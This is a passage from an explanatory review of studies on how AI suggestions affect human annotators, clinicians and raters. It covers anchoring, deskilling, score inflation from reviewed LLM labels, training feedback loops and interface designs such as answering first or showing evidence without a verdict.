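Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving annotators a note without suggestions right after they review suggestions. Annotators who misunderstood the rules would leave compound terms unmarked there too, while those who had stopped looking early would go back to marking them.

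### How physicians monitor their own reasoning

Researchers who want to know whether people choose to follow software can ask them to think aloud as they work. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues did this with physicians and medical students who had to decide whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease.

In the main experiment, 47 novices each diagnosed three patients. For the first patient, they saw only a CT scan. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements and a diagnosis from a supposed AI, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The novices were told in the introduction that the AI was 90% accurate. Two specialists had chosen clear-cut cases, and the scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

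The novices were right 77% of the time without the AI, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The 77% is an imperfect baseline because the novices did those cases first and without a table of measurements. With the table, they might have done better without the AI, in which case the experiment understates the harm from wrong advice and overstates the benefit of correct advice.

Of the 44 novices who saw the wrong advice, 36 had initially reached the correct diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer. At least 12 people, a third of those who had been right, therefore abandoned a correct diagnosis.

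Jussupow and colleagues explain the results through metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A physician can ask whether their own reasoning is sound (self-monitoring) and whether the system's is (system-monitoring). From the recordings, interviews and questionnaires, the researchers identified five patterns:

| Pattern | What the physician does | Result when the AI is wrong |
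|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | sees that the advice and the diagnosis agree | wrong, often because the diagnosis came from the advice |
| Belief conformity | weighs faith in the AI against faith in themselves, without rechecking the data | depends on which belief is stronger |
| Self-justification | rechecks only the evidence for their own diagnosis | depends on whether that diagnosis was right |
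| System-justification | looks for evidence that supports the AI, or for a fault that explains its answer | wrong if they support it, usually right if they find a "fault" |
| Active consideration | rechecks their own reasoning and the AI's | usually right |

Some physicians who examined the data still reasoned badly. One saw several signs of COPD, noticed that the AI had ruled it out, and settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed to fit both the signs and the AI's advice. Another correctly rejected the AI's verdict after deciding that one odd measurement had caused its error. All the measurements supported the correct diagnosis, so the physician had invented this explanation. Physicians who explained the advice away like this were among the more confident, so confidence was a poor sign of sound reasoning.

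Jussupow and colleagues conclude that physicians can keep the final say and still lose much of their agency "without even noticing it". This fits the physicians who built their diagnosis on the AI's verdict, because they did not consider that it might be wrong. It fits less well those who had a correct diagnosis and gave it up out of faith in the AI. They noticed the conflict and reported the lowest confidence of any group, and half of them said they would have liked to ask a human expert. They knew they were deferring, but they had nobody else to consult in the experiment.

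The researchers also tested 12 experienced radiologists, who ignored advice that contradicted them more often than the novices did, even when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists more often settled on a diagnosis that fitted both the advice and their own view. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices', though 12 people are too few to rule out a real difference. Another 21 novices saw the advice only after the scan and measurements. Fewer based their diagnosis on the advice and more ignored it, again with no significant difference in accuracy.

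The patterns come from what people said while thinking aloud, which may have made them reason more deliberately than usual. The advice was also wrong half the time. Jussupow and colleagues estimate that if it had been right 90% of the time, the novices would have diagnosed about 87% of cases correctly, compared with 77% without the AI. People can therefore defer too readily and still make better diagnoses overall.

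In the trials with AI, physicians saw a verdict for every patient, and most of the monitoring began when the verdict contradicted their own judgment. An annotator who passes over an item the AI did not suggest sees no such contradiction. Active consideration may help people catch wrong suggestions, but it cannot help them notice a missing one unless something prompts them to look for it.

### After the assistance ends

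If suggestions affect people's work only while they are on the page, people should go back to working as they did before once the suggestions are gone. The MIT experiment cannot show whether they do, because everyone worked without pre-populated suggestions first and nobody returned to notes without them afterwards.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. The immediate benefit can be large. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not.

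Sánchez also describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of how experienced endoscopists performed without the software after becoming used to it. The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres had performed without AI, and compared those from the three months before the centres introduced the software with those from the three months after.

| | Before | After |
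|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and Sánchez points out that the patients, the season or some other trend could have changed between the two periods. If the endoscopists used AI for only some of the later patients, the two groups may also have differed. Three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts. These are serious weaknesses, so the result is best read as a reason to run better studies.

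Even if the software caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They could have been just as able to recognise an adenoma but less careful in searching for one, perhaps because they had grown used to the software's help. That would be the kind of loss of initiative that Levy and colleagues describe. Testing the endoscopists on still images, which don't require them to search the bowel, could help to distinguish this from a loss of skill.

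The effect on beginners may be different. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with the software performed better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study was also retrospective, and it included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result. Still, beginners may learn from the marks what an adenoma looks like, which experts already know. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that evidence is scarce on whether the software improves endoscopists or deskills them over time.

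Assistance could also have a lasting effect by making people care less about the work. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* argues that highly automated systems can weaken people's sense of agency, which can reduce their motivation and willingness to make an effort. The MIT participants showed little sign of this after a few hours, since they were enthusiastic about the suggestions, but annotation projects can last for weeks. Interface research offers little guidance on longer periods. None of the 161 papers in Bennett and colleagues' review measured outcomes such as motivation or well-being before and after a session, or followed them over the long term.

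## Reviewed labels as data for training and testing models

After an annotation project ends, researchers use the labels to train and test models. A fair test compares a model's answers with answers that people reached without its help. If people started from the model's suggestions, every wrong suggestion they left in place enters the gold standard as a correct answer, and the test marks the model correct when it repeats the mistake.

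Few researchers would choose to test a model this way, but a team can do it by accident if it uses an LLM to save its annotators time, treats the reviewed labels as the gold standard, and then reports how well that same LLM performs. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) expect this to become more common as more systems have people approve an LLM's labels.

### How review inflates a score

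Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of the items. Reviewers leave its right answers alone and accept a share *u* of its errors (the undercorrection rate). The model then matches the reviewed labels wherever it was right and wherever the reviewers accepted an error:

measured accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*u*

If a model is right on 70% of items, and reviewers accept all of its correct labels and half of its wrong ones, it will score 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 85%, when tested against the reviewed labels. Its measured error rate is then 15%, although its true error rate is 30%.

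The software's score is inflated less when reviewers correct more of its wrong suggestions. In the MIT experiment, 85% of the suggested labels were right and the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong ones, so the software would have scored just under 88% against that clinician's labels. If the clinician had accepted half of the wrong labels, as the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study did, the software would have scored almost 93%. Changing right suggestions lowers the score, but the MIT clinicians changed fewer than 1% of them, so this would have made little difference.

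The inflation is a bigger problem when researchers compare models. In the example above, 15% of the gold standard consists of the original model's errors, so a rival model that makes different mistakes is marked wrong on those items even when it is right. If the rival is also right 70% of the time, it scores about 60% (0.70 × 0.85), which is 25 points below the equally accurate original. A rival that was right 85% of the time would score only about 72%.

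Items that reviewers miss distort the results too. If the software finds a share *c* of the real items, and reviewers keep all of these and add a share *r* of the rest, the software's measured recall is *c*/(*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*). In the MIT experiment, the suggestions covered 76% of the items, and the median reviewer marked 58% of the others. Measured against that reviewer's annotations, the software would appear to have found about 85% of the items. Neither the software nor the reviewer marked the remaining items, so nobody would count them as misses.

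### Crowdworkers and GPT-4's themes

Schroeder and colleagues measured the inflation in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York in 2022 about vaccine decisions and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers decided which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

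Each worker saw one of four versions of the task:

- The control version had no suggestions.
- A text version listed GPT-4's themes under the excerpt as "Suggested tags".
- Another text version had the same list but disclosed that it came from AI.
- The pre-filled version had GPT-4's themes already highlighted among the answers.

The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose. The ranges cover the three versions with suggestions.

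| Workers who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the change from 8% to 38% as a rise in full agreement among annotators. But the 38%, which comes from the pre-filled version, covers only labels that GPT-4 had suggested. It does not measure how often all five workers agreed on a theme that GPT-4 left out.

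The researchers then scored GPT-4 using F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For example, a model with 60% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.55. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its F1, averaged over the 20 themes, was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as a text list.

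When the researchers repeated the text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' labels also matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, closer than either matched the control group's labels. LLMs may therefore share some mistakes, in which case labels reviewed with one model's help could also inflate another model's score.

The formula predicts the largest gains where the model and unaided people disagree most, and the results for individual themes broadly fit this prediction. GPT-4's F1 for "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Its F1 for discussion of the post-pandemic future, where it already matched the control group well, stayed at 0.81.

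Some of the rise in GPT-4's score may reflect better labels. Someone with 20 themes to consider can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion would remind them of it. The control group's labels are also an uncertain standard, because agreement between workers was low to moderate on a task with several defensible answers. GPT-4's score of 0.47 may therefore be too low. But the score of 0.79 doesn't show this, since workers who simply followed the suggestions would have produced it too. The community workers who wrote the themes would be better judges of the disputed excerpts, provided they did not know which labels GPT-4 had suggested.

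The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, appearing four times. In the labels of workers who saw the text list, it appeared 19 times and tied for second most common. A health department could plan a different campaign depending on which set of labels it used.

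Workers with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task and the community better. But they did no better on check questions, which workers failed 11.6% of the time overall. Nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed on the answers to these questions, so the questions could detect inattention but not a subtler loss of understanding.

The experiment gives no evidence that the suggestions saved time, but it cannot rule this out. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 66 seconds with pre-filled ones and about 78 with a text list. However, those who saw suggestions also had to rate their accuracy and helpfulness for every excerpt. If the rating took more than 12 seconds, the labelling itself was faster with pre-filled suggestions than without any.

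### Comparisons with blind labels

Crowdworkers who are new to a list of themes have little reason to overrule a suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might behave differently, and a study by pathologists in Taiwan supports this. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an LLM to turn free-text cancer reports into registry entries. Two pathologists labelled 893 reports starting from LLM drafts, and a third settled their disagreements. The system's accuracy against these labels was 92%.

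To check for bias, the pathologists also labelled 196 of the reports without drafts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, differed by an average of only 0.015 between labelling with and without drafts, and the median difference was zero. Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the annotators.

Their other results suggest that the pathologists were willing to overrule the software. Only 16% of the system's answers on whether the cancer had spread to distant organs matched the final labels. The researchers attribute this to differences in how reports and registries record an absence of evidence. If the drafts had the same fault, the pathologists corrected it hundreds of times. Most entries are also facts stated in the report, such as a tumour's receptor status, so an expert can check them quickly.

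This is fairly good evidence that experts can review factual labels without much bias. But an average over many fields can hide a large effect in a few of them. The same pathologists worked both with and without drafts, so memory may have made the two sets of labels more alike. And the 92% still comes from labels that began as drafts. Also reporting the system's accuracy on the 196 blind-labelled reports would have tested the inflation directly.

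*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller comparison on a more subjective task. Two annotators reviewed an LLM's judgements of which emotions 40 pieces of Polish text might evoke. The annotators agreed with each other and with the LLM 70–80% of the time. When they worked without seeing the LLM's judgements, agreement fell only slightly, though the paper gives no figure, and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore used the reviewing method for the next 160 texts.

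On a measure that counts only agreement about which emotions are present, each annotator agreed slightly more with the LLM (0.82 and 0.80) than with the other annotator (0.79). Anchoring would produce this pattern by pulling both annotators towards the same answer, but an LLM whose judgements fell between theirs would also produce it. With only two annotators, the small drop in agreement in the blind round can't show which explanation is right, and the labels could have shifted even though agreement fell only slightly.

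### When agreement stands in for accuracy

Many annotation projects have no independent gold standard, so they report how often annotators agree. When annotators work separately, agreement suggests that their labels are correct, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Agreement is weaker evidence when they review the same AI suggestions, because they may both accept the same mistake.

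Suppose again that a model is wrong on 30% of the items and that each of two reviewers accepts half of its errors. If their choices are independent, both accept the same error on 7.5% of the items and both correct it on another 7.5%. Adding the 70% that the model got right, they agree on 85% of the items. They can discuss the other 15%, but they have no sign that they agree on a wrong answer for 7.5%. That share grows if some errors are more persuasive than others. If both reviewers accept exactly the same half of the errors, they agree on every item and 15% of the labels are wrong. Reviewers did accept the same errors in the MIT experiment, where ten clinicians accepted "persistence" for a cough.

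Fort and Sagot's *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010) could measure both agreement and accuracy. Two annotators marked the part of speech of every word in sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text that already had reference labels. They first worked by hand and later corrected automatic tags on the same sentences, half of which had been tagged by a good tagger and half by a poor one.

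| | Good tagger (96.4% accurate) | Poor tagger (81.6% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's accuracy, by hand | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Annotator 1's accuracy, correcting tags | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2's accuracy, by hand | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Annotator 2's accuracy, correcting tags | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Agreement when correcting tags | 0.983 | 0.944 |

When the annotators tagged by hand, their agreement was 0.947. It was almost the same when they started from the poor tagger's output, although the better annotator's accuracy fell by more than two points. Someone who looked only at agreement would have missed this loss. The loss amounts to about a dozen words in 25 sentences, so it could be the result of one bad session. Fort and Sagot attribute it to a lapse in concentration because the errors were so obvious. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when working without tags.

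With the good tagger, suggestions clearly helped the weaker annotator and did the stronger one little harm. They also cut the time to tag ten sentences from about 7.5 minutes for one annotator and 11.5 for the other to about 2.5 minutes for both. Part of this saving came from typing less in a basic text editor. Tagging, like parsing, covers every word, so annotators can't miss an item because the software left it unmarked. Fort and Sagot point out that this did happen in earlier work on marking names.

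Even Fort and Sagot's reference labels began as a tagger's output, which the Penn Treebank's makers then corrected. Fort and Sagot judged Annotator 1's unaided work on some sentences to be better than the reference. Some of that annotator's apparent errors may therefore be tagger errors in the reference that a reviewer failed to correct.

In a medical example, Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, marked names, dates and other identifying details in 2,100 Australian pathology reports. Two annotators with postgraduate medical qualifications used three methods on 700 reports each:

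| Method | Total hours | Reported agreement | What the agreement score compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotates, the other reviews | 37.4 | 0.956 | the first annotator and the person who edited that work |
| Both annotate independently | 55.2 | 0.934 | two people working separately |
| Both review software's marks | 27.75 | 0.872 and 0.900 | the software and each annotator |

The software halved the total time compared with independent annotation, but the agreement scores measure different things. Only the score for independent annotation measures how well two people agree without seeing each other's work. When one person reviews another's annotations, the score is bound to be high because the reviewer starts with the first person's answers. Jonnagaddala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that review gave better quality than independent annotation, and they recommend it.

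The low scores in the last row mean that the annotators changed much of what the software had marked, mostly by adding items it had missed. Reviewers are supposed to do this, so these scores are not a sign of poor quality either. The paper's abstract calls the quality of pre-annotation unreliable, while its discussion reports little difference in quality. The evidence better supports the discussion, although the main measure compares each annotator with a gold standard made from the two annotators' own labels. If both overlooked a patient's name, it would be missing from the gold standard too, and neither annotator's score would fall.

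Comparing how many items each method labelled is more useful than comparing agreement. Jonnagaddala and colleagues assigned the reports to the methods at random, so each set should contain identifying details at about the same rate. The final labels have 24.5 items per 1,000 words and punctuation marks where the annotators reviewed the software's output, 24.8 where they worked independently, and 25.1 where one reviewed the other. Any loss of items from reviewing the software's output was therefore probably small. Names and dates are easier to spot than compound disease terms, and two people reviewed every report, so one could find what the other overlooked.

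*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) had more participants. Its 18 volunteers divided videos, many of them surveillance footage, into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer annotated five videos with suggested segments and five without. The average time was 190 seconds without suggestions and 146 with them, a 23% reduction. Thirteen of the 18 were faster with suggestions, and the researchers report a median improvement of 35% for these 13.

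To measure accuracy, Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's segments with the consensus of everyone who had annotated the same video. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, people with suggestions scored 0.64 and people without them scored 0.63. They take this as evidence that the suggestions did not distort anyone's judgement, arguing that passively accepting wrong suggestions would have moved people away from the consensus.

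Three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the suggestions. If those three accepted the same wrong boundary, they would need only one more person to form a majority, and the consensus would shift towards the error. The scores of people with suggestions could then stay level or rise. These people did agree more with each other (0.67 against 0.62), which could mean that they found clearer boundaries or that they followed the software. A consensus made only from the three people without suggestions would be a better standard.

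The researchers also report that segments were more visually coherent with suggestions (0.41) than without them (0.28). They measured coherence with the same family of image model that had produced the suggestions, so segments closer to the suggestions would tend to score higher even if they were no better. The study provides good evidence that suggestions saved time, but weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same.

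The time saved by pre-annotation varies widely, even within one research programme. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development*, reported savings of between 2.89% and 29.1% per item. In a fuller study, *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2013) had 1,400 clinical trial announcements annotated twice, with suggestions from dictionary matching. Jonnagaddala and colleagues report that the 2013 study found a significant time saving. They also cite a French project in which pre-annotation seemed to improve quality without reducing the total time. Double annotation protects against one annotator's slips, but not against a dictionary error that both annotators accept.

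A project can use suggestions for most of its documents and still measure agreement between annotators properly. *From annotation to adaptation* (2026) describes a corpus of 490 French clinical documents in which two annotators labelled about 50 from scratch, without seeing each other's work, to measure their agreement. Their agreement shows whether people understand the task in the same way, but a blind audit of the reviewed labels would be needed to find how many of the software's errors remain in the other roughly 440 documents.

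### The training loop

Reviewed labels can also affect the next model trained on them. A model trained to find diseases in notes learns what to find from marked phrases and what to ignore from unmarked text. When reviewers overlook a disease that the software missed, the unmarked mention teaches the next model to ignore it too. That model then suggests labels for the next batch of notes, where similar mentions may go unmarked again.

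Reviewers can break the loop if they add enough of the missing items. If software finds 76% of the items and reviewers add 58% of the rest, the training set contains about 90% of them. If the next model learned to find exactly those 90% and reviewers again added 58% of the rest, the next training set would contain almost 96%. The data would improve with each round, but more slowly than with more thorough reviewers.

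The danger is greater for kinds of items that reviewers seldom add. If a model cannot tell the marked examples of some kind from the unmarked ones, and so follows the majority, it will learn to mark that kind of item only if people marked more than half of the examples. In the MIT experiment, median recall on unsuggested compound terms was 64% without suggestions and 31% with them. At these rates, such a model would learn to mark these terms if trained on the unassisted labels, but not if trained on the reviewed ones. Real models can use more context than this, and the MIT figures are imprecise, but a modest loss of initiative could clearly have a large effect on the next model.

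Wrong labels can persist in a similar way. Random errors partly cancel out in a large training set, but a model can learn errors that follow a pattern. When Fort and Sagot's more accurate annotator worked by hand, the errors were scattered. With the good tagger's suggestions, the errors became more systematic. The annotator typically marked past participles as adjectives, as the tagger did.

Langner and colleagues trained small models on emotion labels from the LLM DeepSeek-V3 and tested them against labels from the same LLM. Some F1 scores were above 0.95, for example on whether a text seemed trustworthy. These scores measure how well the small models reproduce DeepSeek's judgements, including any mistakes. The two human annotators had checked 200 of the dataset's 10,000 texts.

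Some projects give reviewers no chance to correct the software's labels. For the French clinical corpus, software marked the spans that described patients' symptoms and other characteristics, and annotators added information about time. Nobody asked them to check or change the software's spans, so any symptom it missed stayed unmarked, however attentive the annotators were.

The evidence that any of this makes later models worse is indirect. The closest example is *tagtog*, in which Cejuela, McQuilton and colleagues (2014) repeatedly retrained a program to find gene names in articles about fruit flies. They first trained it on 20 articles that a curator had annotated by hand. The program then annotated 99 more, and the curator corrected the results. Counting each gene once per article, the program's precision was 0.82 when measured against the corrected annotations.

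The researchers retrained the program on all 119 articles and tested it on 20 new ones that the curator had annotated by hand. Precision fell to 0.45, even though the program had learned from six times as many articles. We would expect this drop if the corrected labels had inflated the program's score in the first test. But the two tests used different articles, and the new ones may have been harder. Cejuela and colleagues give another explanation, that the program missed many genes that an article named only once, but such misses lower recall and do not explain a drop in precision.

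After another 312 articles from five curators, precision on the same 20 hand-annotated articles rose to 0.64, so the program still improved when trained on a mixture of manual and corrected labels. It might have improved more with labels made entirely by hand. Cejuela and colleagues did not train a second program on hand-made labels for the same articles, so their results don't show how much harm the loop does.

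## How the form of assistance changes what people contribute

A project that wants fewer AI errors in its labels can switch to a more accurate model, or it can keep the same model and present its output differently, for example by hiding the suggestions until the annotator has given an answer. The second approach can work only if the form of assistance itself affects how people perform.

### What a fair comparison needs

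To test this claim, researchers have to give different groups the same items and the same AI output, mistakes included, and vary only the presentation. The groups need similar people, the same instructions and the same amount of practice. One group should work without AI, because comparing two designs can't establish that either is better than no help. Researchers also need to score items with correct suggestions, wrong suggestions and no suggestions separately. Otherwise a design that makes people ignore all advice could look like one that helps them spot mistakes.

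The two stages of the MIT experiment do not meet these conditions, because they used different notes and everyone did Stage 1 first. The experiment therefore does not establish that label recommendations are safe and pre-populated suggestions are not.

Stage 2 allows a closer comparison, because its control group still had label recommendations and differed from the other groups mainly in starting with an unmarked note. But that group was tiny, and the pre-populated suggestions also gave the other groups extra information, because a box around a phrase shows the annotator where an item is. The help therefore differed in content as well as form.

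Other experiments come closer to a fair test by varying when people see the AI's answer, how much effort they must make first, and how much of the AI's output they see.

### Seeing the answer before or after a first judgement

People who see an AI's answer first may anchor on it. If they commit to their own answer first, they can compare the two, though they may then anchor on their own.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested both arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight completed a provisional reading first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

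The correct answers came from earlier readings by 10 to 13 radiologists. The two accuracy rows in the table cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings marked as present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
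| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who saw the AI first agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was 91%, compared with 90% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. High accuracy was easy to reach because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%.

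Findings just above and just below the 60% threshold should look much alike, so a sudden jump there in how often radiologists marked them would suggest that the flag itself had influenced their decisions. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the AI's output from the start and 11 points when they read the X-ray first.

The flags probably explain little of the second group's jump, because its members revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing them. That was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. They resisted wrong advice slightly better because they took little advice of any kind, much like the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who also answered first.

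The effect of timing also depended on how urgent the finding was. When the AI flagged something that did not need urgent care, 76% of the radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked the finding as present, compared with 65% of those who read the image first. For critical findings, the shares were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder when a mistake could endanger the animal. Fogliato and colleagues added this analysis after seeing their main results, so it needs confirmation.

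Making a provisional reading did not measurably lengthen the work, though times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. The radiologists who read first still rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2). Experts may feel that a tool slows them down if they have to reopen a finished case, even when the work takes no longer.

The groups were small, and five of the 24 radiologists originally selected did not complete the task. Chance could also explain most of the differences in the table. There is reasonable evidence that timing changes agreement with the AI, but no good evidence that it changes accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues cite two similar experiments with laypeople. One found slightly better predictions when people answered first, and the other found no difference.

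Some annotation projects have people make their own judgements before anyone considers an LLM's labels. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators label short sentences with what they reveal about the speaker. "My wife is smart", for example, suggests an adult. A senior expert later reviewed some of the disagreements. Gao and colleagues had annotators judge first because of the anchoring reported by Choi and colleagues and by Schroeder and colleagues.

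The team did not run a version that showed the LLM's labels first, so the project cannot show how much anchoring the delay prevented. Although the annotators judged each sentence without seeing the LLM's answer, the model had helped shape the guidelines they followed. The team had used GPT-4o to look for patterns in earlier annotations, and language experts drew on its summaries when they rewrote the guidelines.

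### Making people think before they accept

People may save effort by forming a general impression of how good the AI is and acting on that instead of checking each suggestion. If so, an explanation may not help, because its presence can make the AI look competent even to someone who does not read it.

Medicine has long used checklists and compulsory pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether similar devices would make people more careful with AI advice. They asked 199 US crowdworkers to look at photographs of meals, choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

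A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four. Each worker tried two versions of the task, drawn at random. Some versions showed the advice and an explanation at once, with or without a note when the AI was unsure. Three others made people do something first:

- In one, workers had to click a button to see the advice.
- In another, they had to choose an answer and could then change it.
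- In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the photograph.

The first two rows of the table show how often workers chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Click, answer or wait first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
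| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When workers saw wrong advice immediately, their success rate fell from 49% to 8%. The three slower designs recovered slightly less than half of that loss. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

The mistakes in this experiment resemble the omissions that annotators have to find. When the simulated AI was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates in the photograph and suggested replacing another ingredient. Workers had to notice what it had missed to do better. But they also saw the wrong suggestion, so the results combine the effects of the omission and the bad advice.

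The slower designs did not improve overall performance. The averages imply that workers using them did about 5 points worse than the others when the AI's advice was right, which nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where it was wrong. If the AI had been wrong only one time in ten and both effects had stayed the same, the slower designs would have lowered the overall score by 2 to 3 points. This estimate is rough, but slowing people down is clearly most useful when the AI makes many mistakes or when each mistake is serious.

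Some of the gain may also come from workers avoiding the advice rather than thinking harder about it, since a worker who never clicked the button was working without AI. Similarly, the radiologists who read their X-rays first mostly kept the answers they already had.

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The direct comparison only partly supports this. Workers found the slower designs more complex than immediate advice, but their ratings for trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. The claim rests more on correlations between individual workers' ratings and their performance. Workers who trusted or liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong, but this could simply mean that trusting people follow bad advice more often.

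The researchers also divided workers by need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that the slower designs were more helpful to workers with a high need for cognition. When the advice was wrong, the share of these workers who made both choices correctly rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other workers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

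But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Also, a gain that is significant in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. The slower designs may favour people who like to think, but the evidence is modest.

Which action requires effort also matters. In Beck and colleagues' study, crowdworkers had to type in a figure only if they rejected the AI's, and this made them reject fewer. The designs in the meal experiment required effort before workers saw the advice, so they had to make that effort whether they later agreed or not.

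### Answers, explanations, confidence scores and evidence

An AI can give its answer alone or add its reasons, its confidence or the material it used. More information should make mistakes easier to catch, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated these elements in a fact-checking experiment (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, written out its reasoning, and given a verdict with a confidence score. Ten separate groups, each with about 72 raters, saw different parts of this output or none of it. One group saw two opposing cases, as in a debate.

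This comes close to a fair test, because the help for most groups came from the same AI output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on about 60% of these, while unaided raters were right on 69%. The table compares several groups with the unaided raters.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
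| No help | 71% correct | 62% correct |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79% correct | 64% correct, no clear change |
| Verdict only | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | worse |
| All of these and confidence | 84% correct | worse |
| Two opposing cases | no clear change | no clear change |

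The fullest explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Adding a confidence score did not prevent the harm, which fits the failure of the confidence flags in the MIT experiment. Only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73%.

Jain and colleagues conclude that evidence without a verdict is the only form of help that was useful when the AI was right and harmless when it was wrong. This is plausible, but the contrast with a verdict alone is less clear. A verdict alone also helped when it was right. When it was wrong, raters scored somewhat lower than those without help, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage of evidence over verdicts with confidence scores is better supported, since evidence gave significantly higher accuracy overall.

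Calling the evidence "wrong" whenever the verdict was wrong is also a problem, because the AI may have found a good source and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In that case, raters who saw only the quotations would have received correct information, while those who saw the verdict would also have received the mistake. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Part of the benefit of showing only quotations may therefore come from removing the mistaken verdict rather than from presenting the same information better.

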